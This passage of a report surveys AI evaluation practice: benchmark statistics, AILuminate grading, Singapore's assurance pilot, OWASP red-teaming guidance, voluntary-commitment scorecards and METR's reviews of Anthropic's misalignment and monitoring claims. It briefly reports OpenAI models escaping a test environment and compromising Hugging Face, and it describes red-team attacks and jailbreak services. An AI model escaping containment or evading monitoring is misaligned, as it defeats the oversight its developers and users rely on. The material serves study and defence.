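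The technique also revealed patterns in the benchmarks that an average score hides. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, word problems about small tables and logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on any one table problem than on any one logic question, but their results varied more from one table problem to another. A user could therefore learn which table problems to avoid, but would find the mistakes in logic harder to predict.

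No statistical model can fix a poor choice of questions. "Questions of this kind" means questions like those in the benchmark, which are probably not a random sample of any larger set. The company's customers have their own software and their own way of describing a fault, so for them the true uncertainty is larger than 4.7 points, and nobody can calculate from the test how much larger.

### AILuminate, the industry's graded test

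NIST and the network explain how to test and leave the evaluator to decide what score is good enough. In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, released version 1.0 of AILuminate, a finished test that gives the model a grade. It measures how often a chat model gives a harmful answer when a user's request invites one. In the network's terms, this is closer to propensity than to capability.

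Version 1.0 has twelve hazard categories. Some concern physical harm, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. Others include hate, defamation, invasion of privacy, and unqualified advice on subjects like medicine or law. MLCommons published a set of practice prompts but keeps the official test prompts hidden so that developers cannot train their models on them. A group of language models, also hidden from developers, then judges whether each answer breaks the rules for its category.

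Four of the five grades depend on a reference built from openly available models. If the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts, a model with a rate of 1% to 3% (half to one and a half times the reference rate) is "Good". A model below 1% is "Very Good". A model above 3% is "Fair" up to 6%, which is three times the reference rate, and "Poor" beyond that. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit of fewer than 0.1% harmful answers.

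A relative grade is easy for a buyer to understand, and it avoids an argument over how many harmful answers are acceptable. But "Good" means only about as safe as the reference. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one, an unchanged model could drop a grade. Each test in version 1.0 consists of one prompt and one answer, so it will miss a model that gives a harmful answer only after extended persuasion. A model that refused every request would score extremely well but be useless to the software company.

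### NIST's hidden questions

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. It too uses hidden data, but measures ability rather than harmful answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two ways to take part. Researchers can contribute data and tasks, and in return NIST tests leading models on them. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same tasks.

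The first tests, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, are for models that process images as well as text. NIST plans to add language tasks and other kinds of AI over four phases, starting with a small number of outside models. It has warned that early results will be of little use for predicting performance elsewhere, and that publishing a score is not an endorsement. PYMNTS linked the launch to reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Those reports strengthen the case for testing in a closed setting, though hidden data mainly protects against developers tuning their models to a well-known benchmark.

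Outsiders cannot check the answer key of a hidden benchmark. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and when they used a subset without those errors, nearly every AI agent turned out to be better at predicting its own failures. When a benchmark is hidden, everyone depends on its owner to find such mistakes.

### TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which introduces NIST AI 200-2, a method for an organisation to design its own assessment around its own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI RMF calls for. The method covers every kind of AI and is about the effects of a system in use, whereas NIST AI 800-2 is mostly about the abilities of a model. Comments closed on 6 October, and the document remains a draft.

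Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance staff, lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. They result in a set of "Events" and "Tools" that generate data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure. For the software company, an event might be a two-week trial in which half of the support staff work from the model's drafts. The tools might be a timer and a review of the answers sent, and the blocks might be time saved and mistakes that reached customers.

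Such a trial could overturn the benchmark result. The company assumed that checking a draft takes four minutes. If wrong drafts are plausible enough that staff need five, the average time per question at 70% accuracy is 5 + 6 × 0.3 = 6.8 minutes, which is worse than having no model. This problem could not be found from a benchmark score. However, the results of a custom assessment can't be compared with those of other organisations, and an organisation can design the assessment to produce a flattering result.

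### One model under six documents

Suppose the company has its result of 70% on 200 questions, with ten runs each and one untuned prompt, and has then run the two-week trial. The model also gave harmful answers to 0.8% of AILuminate's prompts, against 2% for the reference. The documents would lead to different conclusions about whether it is good enough:

| Document | What the company can conclude | Good enough? |
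|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Between 68.6% and 71.4% on these 200 questions, above the two thirds it needs | Yes, for a claim limited to these questions |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Between 65.3% and 74.7% on questions of this kind | Not shown |
| Network's best practice | An untuned prompt may understate the model; tuning leaves about 50 questions for the final score | Not settled |
| AILuminate | "Very Good" on harmful answers, nothing on correct ones | Yes, for a different purpose |
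| AITE | No suitable task yet for a text-only support model | No result |
| TEVV-Athlon | Staff take 6.8 minutes per question instead of six | No |

The company could truthfully advertise only the first result and the AILuminate grade. A customer who reads that a model "performed well in testing aligned with NIST guidance" should ask whether the claim covers only the questions tested, all questions of that kind, or performance on a job. The staff trial deserves the most weight in a decision to buy because it measured what the company wanted. The benchmark was worth running first because it would have ruled out a very poor model for much less money.

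### Comments on the NIST draft

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make reliability, which the table leaves out, an objective in its own right beside accuracy. Two models can both score 70% on a 200-question benchmark even if one always answers the same 140 questions correctly and the other has a 70% chance on every question, every time. A company could avoid using the first model for the questions it fails, but the second could fail on any question. The chance that the second model answers a given question correctly ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

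Researchers at Princeton University divide reliability into four parts: consistency from run to run, robustness to small changes such as a reworded request, predictability (whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). In more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability improved only slightly. They describe these findings as preliminary, and the findings rest on few benchmarks and on models now at least a year old.

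NIST's draft already allows for repeated runs, but mainly as a way to trade cost against uncertainty. The researchers would make them a basic requirement and use five per task. They would also have evaluators vary the wording and the test conditions, which multiplies the cost again. The extra testing seems well worth the expense for an agent that issues refunds by itself, but it matters less for drafts that a person checks. The researchers similarly say that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists someone but too little for one that acts alone. Their request also fits NIST's own work, since the AI RMF already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and the mixed models in NIST AI 800-3 can separate a model's inconsistency from the difficulty of the questions.

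EPIC (2026), a privacy and civil liberties group, joined 17 other organisations in a comment about discrimination, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance. The Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes applying the draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers, looking for racial bias and steering (directing buyers to different areas by race). The Alliance concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. A model could answer every factual question about mortgages correctly and still send Black and white buyers with the same budget to different neighbourhoods. An evaluator who had defined the objective as accuracy would miss this even after following all nine practices.

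The coalition therefore wants NIST to add two tests for systems in fields such as housing, lending and employment. One checks for disparate treatment, where changing only the person's race or another protected trait changes the output. The other checks for disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group overall. The coalition also asks NIST to support benchmarks made for those fields and to recommend human review alongside automated scoring. In the housing test, people reading the raw data caught invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed, but the letter gives no figures for how often that happened.

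In several of its requests, the coalition asks NIST to "require" things, which a voluntary document can't do. General guidance on benchmarks also can't include a suitable test for every industry. But the coalition's central point is sound, and adding a worked example on discrimination would take NIST little work. Politics may be the bigger obstacle, because officials told to remove diversity from the AI RMF may be wary of adding anything that sounds similar.

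The Box Commons pointed out a more practical gap in the draft, which has no advice on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one. Insurers have started using test results to set prices, but developers keep updating their models, so the software company's 70% result could be out of date by the time its contract starts.

NIST has not published a revised draft, so none of these comments has produced a visible change. NIST also said it did not plan to publish the feedback, and the letters are public because their senders posted them. The network's July document gives a rough idea of how the institutes received the two main requests. It refers readers to the Princeton group's research on the reliability of agents, but it leaves out propensity tests, the category where a test for racial steering would most naturally belong.

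## Red teaming and testing of finished applications

The software company's benchmark result covers only the model, which is one part of the product customers use. Suppose the company stops having staff check the drafts and lets customers question a chatbot directly. The chatbot searches the company's manuals and passes the best match to the model. If the search finds the right page for 80% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly, customers get a correct answer based on the manuals 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time. A better model that answered 99% correctly would raise this only to 79%. Improving the search to 95% would raise it to 90%, but testing the model alone would not show that the search needed improving.

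The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the other usual parts of such a product: a filter on what users type, a filter on what the model produces, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and an outside source of knowledge such as the manuals. Any of these can fail even when the model works as its developer intended.

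Some of these failures expose data. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, mentions attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than faults in the model. Other failures depend on who is asking. When testers asked a carmaker's Japanese chatbot in English about the alcohol limit for drivers, it gave the limits of English-speaking countries. A general-knowledge benchmark might have marked that answer correct, although those limits are mostly much higher than Japan's.

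### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot to find out how companies could test finished applications. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Each application had to be live or being prepared for launch, and an outside party had to test the application itself, not just the model or the company's paperwork. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for the public or customers.

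Each organisation chose which risks to test, and their main concern was inaccuracy. Their other choices varied with the product. The concern with a chatbot serving Malaysian public bodies was content that would offend local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. The makers of a tool for screening job candidates compared its results by sex and race. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

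Ready-made benchmarks were of little use for most of this, except when testing for harmful content in products for outside users. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Even a hospital with years of patient records had to have some of them re-annotated before software could mark answers against them.

Changi General Hospital uses a model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up checks for each patient. The obvious test is to compare the final summary and recommendation with a doctor's. SoftServe, the testing firm, added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model had extracted with a doctor's list, and the other applied the medical guideline's decision tree to those facts to find the correct recommendation. If the application recommended a check in five years instead of three, the hospital could then tell whether the model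 had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Both checks ran as ordinary scripts, so they didn't rely on a second language model.

Most testers used language models to grade answers, usually with people checking a sample. AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard measure of "faithfulness" to a source can mean two things: that the source supports the answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. A summary that adds "the patient does not smoke" to a report that never mentions smoking would fail under the first meaning and pass under the second. An overall score can also hide an error in the one fact that matters, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report. The foundation therefore recommends involving experts throughout, from choosing risks to interpreting results, and found that organisations underestimated how much of the experts' time this would take.

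Many of the tests took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, a modest effort for a product used in a hospital or bank. But IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, so the pilot provides no evidence that the applications were safe or became safer. It does provide good evidence of what testing involves and where difficulties arise. Ten of the testers used their own proprietary platforms, and some were reluctant to reveal their methods, which makes it harder to turn their experience into a standard. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, records that the work has continued in a permanent form since July 2025.

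### From the pilot to the starter kit

IMDA drew on the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies for its starter kit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the consultation draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The January 2026 version adds bias in decision-making.

A company using the kit picks the risks that apply and sets a threshold for each before testing. It then tests the application's output and, especially if the results are disappointing, its components. It can test a component by itself or switch it off and see what changes. Component tests are useful even when the answers look right, because a chatbot may give a correct answer after retrieving an irrelevant page. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the kit has no common pass mark.

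IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A chatbot that passes all 200 could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 1,500 failures in 100,000 conversations.

For rarer failures, IMDA repeats an estimate from the pilot's report that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That estimate is far too low. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. At a 0.01% failure rate, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The correct figure strengthens IMDA's conclusion that companies worried about rare failures need people or programs to search for them deliberately.

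### What OWASP asks of a red team

A red team does that search. OWASP divides the work into four phases, which cover the model, its safeguards, the rest of the system, and finally the people and other software that use it. In the last phase, a team might examine whether staff trust the chatbot too much or whether a wrong answer spreads into other business processes. Problems found in the model become test cases for the later phases, because a good filter may make them harmless.

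OWASP wants the team to combine knowledge of AI, security testing, social science and ethics, with outside experts where possible. It quotes NIST's Generative AI Profile, which links the quality of the results to the team's background and recommends expertise in the field where the product will be used. For the software company, that means including someone who has answered customers' questions, as well as people who know how to break into systems. OWASP also takes its advice on scope from the profile. Before starting, a team should decide which stage of the product's life it is testing, whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem, and where the risk comes from.

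Written rules of engagement then cover the test environment, approved tools, data handling and emergency procedures, and the scope lists anything off limits. The software company would probably give its team a copy of the chatbot with invented customer records. This protects real customers, but the copy needs the same permissions as the live system, or the team could miss the kind of fault that affected Copilot.

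The team should start testing early in development and continue regularly. It also has to repeat each attack, because a model's answers vary between attempts. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The team also needs a rule for how many successes count as a vulnerability. OWASP suggests that one success may be enough for some attacks, with more tests afterward to see whether the team can reproduce it.

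Each finding goes into a report with the test, the evidence, the likely impact and a recommended fix. OWASP offers four levels of severity, from critical (an immediate danger to safety or security) to low, but expects organisations to define their own, so the same finding could be rated critical at one company and medium at another. Critical findings go to senior management. Staff outside the red team usually make the repairs, and the red team then tests again.

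A red-team report with no findings is hard to interpret, because the product may be sound or the team may have been weak. OWASP suggests counting vulnerabilities and weighing their severity, but says the main measure of success is whether the team tested the agreed scenarios. This is the right priority, since a team paid by the number of faults would look for easy ones. OWASP has since published criteria for choosing a supplier, which help buyers recognise "jailbreak-only" offerings, superficial services that only try to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

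### One term for unlike practices

Red teaming was much less organised when *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises. Five were company tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, where visitors attacked models from several companies.

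The exercises differed widely in who took part and how long they lasted. The testers were chosen experts, crowd workers, conference visitors or other language models. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowd workers spent around 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People short of time tended to return to whatever kind of harmful answer was easiest to get, so harder problems may have gone untested. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

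Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks. Of these, 69 covered only risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data. Some papers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with the training data.

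Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". That is a fair judgement of the public claims but a weaker one of the companies' work because, as they acknowledge, the six cases came from published reports and companies may do much more in private. The researchers proposed a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, and a minimum report covering the resources used, success against the original goals, the fixes, and any other tests of the same system.

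The later guidance answers many of those questions, as a comparison with the six cases shows:

| | OWASP's guide | IMDA's starter kit | Cases in Feffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Specialists in several fields, with outsiders where possible | Developers, testing teams or outside firms | Experts, crowd workers or language models |
| What they can reach | The whole system and its users, within written rules | The application's output, then its components | Usually a model, through an API |
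| When | Throughout development and use | Mainly before launch | One round or several |
| What they report | Evidence, severity and a fix for each finding | Results against thresholds set beforehand | Examples of harmful output published in three of six cases |
| What follows | Repairs and a retest | The organisation decides on repairs, and may retest | Various repairs, often without details; no model withheld |

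Guides have also become more specific about procedure. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) includes examples of the documents a team should produce. OWASP followed its guide with a manual that covers eight phases, from planning to repair, and was open for public comment in July 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says it pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in future. Successful attacks also become routine tests for later versions of the product. At least for organisations that follow the manual, this would address one of the main complaints of Feffer and colleagues, that nobody could tell whether developers had fixed the problems red teams found.

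Red teaming still has no settled meaning. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, from the UK's communications regulator, describes attacking a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can produce harmful content. OWASP also includes servers, suppliers and staff. In June 2025, the AI Verify Foundation treated red teaming as adversarial and counted simulations of ordinary users separately. Seven months later its parent, IMDA, put both under red teaming but limited the term to the content an application produces. A test in which confused but polite customers question the software company's chatbot would therefore count as red teaming under IMDA's definition but not under the foundation's. Because a claim that a product was red-teamed could refer to any of these, a buyer should ask what the exercise covered.

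### A common vocabulary for attacks

NIST's November 2026 draft vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, addresses part of this problem. Hamin wrote it with four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. It builds on an earlier NIST series. According to NIST, it focuses on AI agents and gives them a separate index of attacks.

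The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Describing the attacker in these terms would help with the disagreement that Feffer and colleagues found among researchers. Someone who can only type questions into the software company's chatbot is a different threat from someone who can alter the manuals it searches, and red-team reports are easier to compare when they state which attacker the team imitated. NIST designed the indexes so that people can cite individual entries, and it hopes that other standards and practice guides will use the same terms.

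However, a vocabulary of attacks can't cover everything that goes wrong in an application. The carmaker's chatbot gave foreign alcohol limits to people who had asked a question in English. No attacker was involved, so a team that worked only from a list of attacks would have had no reason to test that question.

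## Reporting to the public, and being scored by outsiders

The company that orders a benchmark or red-team exercise usually keeps the results, and everyone else learns only what it chooses to publish. Voluntary reporting schemes encourage companies to publish more. Some outsiders grade companies on what they have published, and a few reviewers have read unpublished material.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

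The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which led to an international code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* explains how the OECD then designed a reporting framework for the code with experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The OECD tested the framework in mid-2024 and launched it at a summit in France in February 2025.

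According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, organisations fill in a questionnaire on seven areas: identifying risks, information security, transparency, governance, authenticating content, safety research, and advancing human and global interests. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name and encourages yearly updates.

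The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations. By September 2025, when the OECD analysed the first round, there were 25. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu among the respondents, along with advisory, research and educational institutions.

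The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* presents the scheme as a standardised way for organisations to show that they align with the code, but the organisations describe themselves and nobody checks their answers. The OECD warns that taking part does not mean complying with any other framework, and CADE adds that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

The reports are also hard to compare because organisations that do very different work, such as a university and OpenAI, answer the same questions. Even two developers could respond very differently to a question about assessing risk. One might describe an experiment with 120 novices, while the other writes that it assesses risks regularly. The OECD would publish both answers without grading them.

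The OECD's analysis found that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" of evaluation. But the organisations had volunteered and were describing their own work, and a company with poor practices had little reason to take part. The OECD presented a second version of the framework in June 2026 and encouraged organisations that wanted to be in the next analysis to use it by 1 September.

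### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House about their generative models, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised to:

1. red-team their models
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights
4. encourage outsiders to report faults, for example by paying bounties
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
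6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
7. do research on risks to society
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. One of the four indicators from the seventh commitment is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection got that point, which required a company to identify such a team publicly and to have documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

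Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, which is a plausible explanation for commitments such as advancing "privacy".

The scores were based only on documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, not on leaks, press reports or outside analysis. A company could therefore control its score by deciding what to publish.

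| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

(The paper's text lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

The average was 53%. The six Frontier Model Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. These two comparisons are nearly the same, because six of the seven July signatories were forum members by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%. The study can't separate the effect of signing early from that of membership, or from the fact that these companies are mostly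 large and build the best-known models. It also can't show how much of this work the companies would have done without making any promises.

### What a zero means

An average of 53.3% amounts to 256 of 480 points. For the other 224, Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that the company had done what it promised. This is weaker than evidence of a broken promise, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their work. A company could keep the other seven without publishing anything and score zero on most of them.

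The security of model weights had the lowest average, 17%. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. Google and Amazon must have had one point each, which gives (3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3) / 16 = 16.7%. (The paper's results section has 22.9%, a figure that does not fit the individual scores.)

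A score of zero here is weak evidence that a company is careless. Describing its defences in detail would help thieves, and some of the 16 companies largely use other companies' models, so they have few weights to protect. Meta was giving away the weights of its flagship models at the time. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so a company can disclose something about its security without giving thieves detailed help.

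A company's silence about bounties is much stronger evidence that it doesn't have one, because a company with a bounty would want to advertise it to attract reports. The average score on the fourth commitment was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. A company that promised to publish information and didn't has also broken its promise. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed five points, two of them for failing to report its model's limitations and suitable uses.

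A point can be as uninformative as a zero. The fifth commitment, on marking AI-generated content, had an average of 92.2%, partly because eight companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. Without the 32 points from those full marks, the overall average falls to 50% (224 out of 448). All 16 companies also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they had joined the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

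Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and apply only to companies able to carry them out. They also want a way for the public to verify the results, such as a report from each company six months after signing. President Trump's accord of September 2026 allows stronger checking because it uses outside auditors, but it doesn't require their findings to be published, so anyone who repeated this study on the new promises might have little to score.

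### From guidance to grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and leaves more to its graders' judgement. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes the index twice a year to create what it calls "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

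The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Several indicators are based directly on voluntary guidance. Under information sharing, a company gets credit for reporting under the Hiroshima framework, signing the EU's code of practice and keeping the promises made in Seoul in 2024. For safety frameworks, the institute borrowed indicators from SaferAI, a research group that rates how companies identify, evaluate, treat and govern risks. Other indicators use results, such as scores on published safety benchmarks.

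The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Two questions ask about outside evaluators' financial and other ties to the company, since a tester who depends on the company for income may not be very independent. Seven graders then read the evidence. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded the campaign group Encode. Each gave letter grades only in the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

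| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D | Yes |
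| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, and answering does not guarantee a good result, as Z.ai's grades show. But the Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which had answered earlier surveys but not this one. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and outsiders can't tell how much of the fall is due to its safety work and how much to its not answering the survey.

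Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be made safe and controllable. A company could handle its models carefully and still lose marks for disagreeing with the campaigners behind that call. Graders set their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much this lowered any company's grade.

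The graders also want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, which is a matter of technical dispute. A company that followed the GovAI researchers' advice not to let risk thresholds determine its release decisions could lose marks.

Some companies dispute the criticisms. The panel faulted Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an air strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny US allegations of ties to the Chinese military.

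The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development. The graders were not persuaded by Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors and told the company to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That conclusion is much firmer than most of the grades because it rests on published policies that anyone can compare.

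### A reviewer who saw the private version

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on its models' risks. In the spring of 2026, METR, the non-profit evaluator whose Chris Painter had criticised Anthropic's change of policy, reviewed parts of the first report using unpublished documents that the index's graders could not read. The report put the risk of catastrophe from models automating research at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic was expected to revise its public text, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the original and one that anticipated the changes.

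The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August 2026 and deals at length with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

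Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

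Access changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring in particular. Examples that the company had left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving out this information had made Anthropic look better, whereas in the White House study missing information could only lower a company's score. Graders who rely on public documents can therefore score a company too high or too low, and they have no way of knowing which.

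Anthropic has since let METR see much more. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026) reported in October that six METR staff now had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

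In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of how the public and private reports differed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate if that estimate was right, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean well below two.

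METR had greater access, but the public could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

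Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had argued against this kind of outcome six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that the science is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's verdict. If evaluators published their evidence, other companies could try the same safety methods, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

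Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since details of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. But it applies mainly to the methods and is a weaker reason for withholding a result such as "about two". That figure was more useful to the public than the statement it got in August.

### After release

Even a reviewer with full access describes a company at one date, and safeguards can fail later, however carefully they were tested before release. In March 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-4, a report on gaps in monitoring AI systems after release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The gap was in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

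When something goes wrong, several organisations may each have part of the evidence. Suppose the software company's chatbot shows one customer another customer's contract. The company has a record of the conversation and can switch the chatbot off. The developer of the rented model may know that the same thing has happened elsewhere. The customer who was shown the contract may have been the first to notice, but does not know whom to tell.

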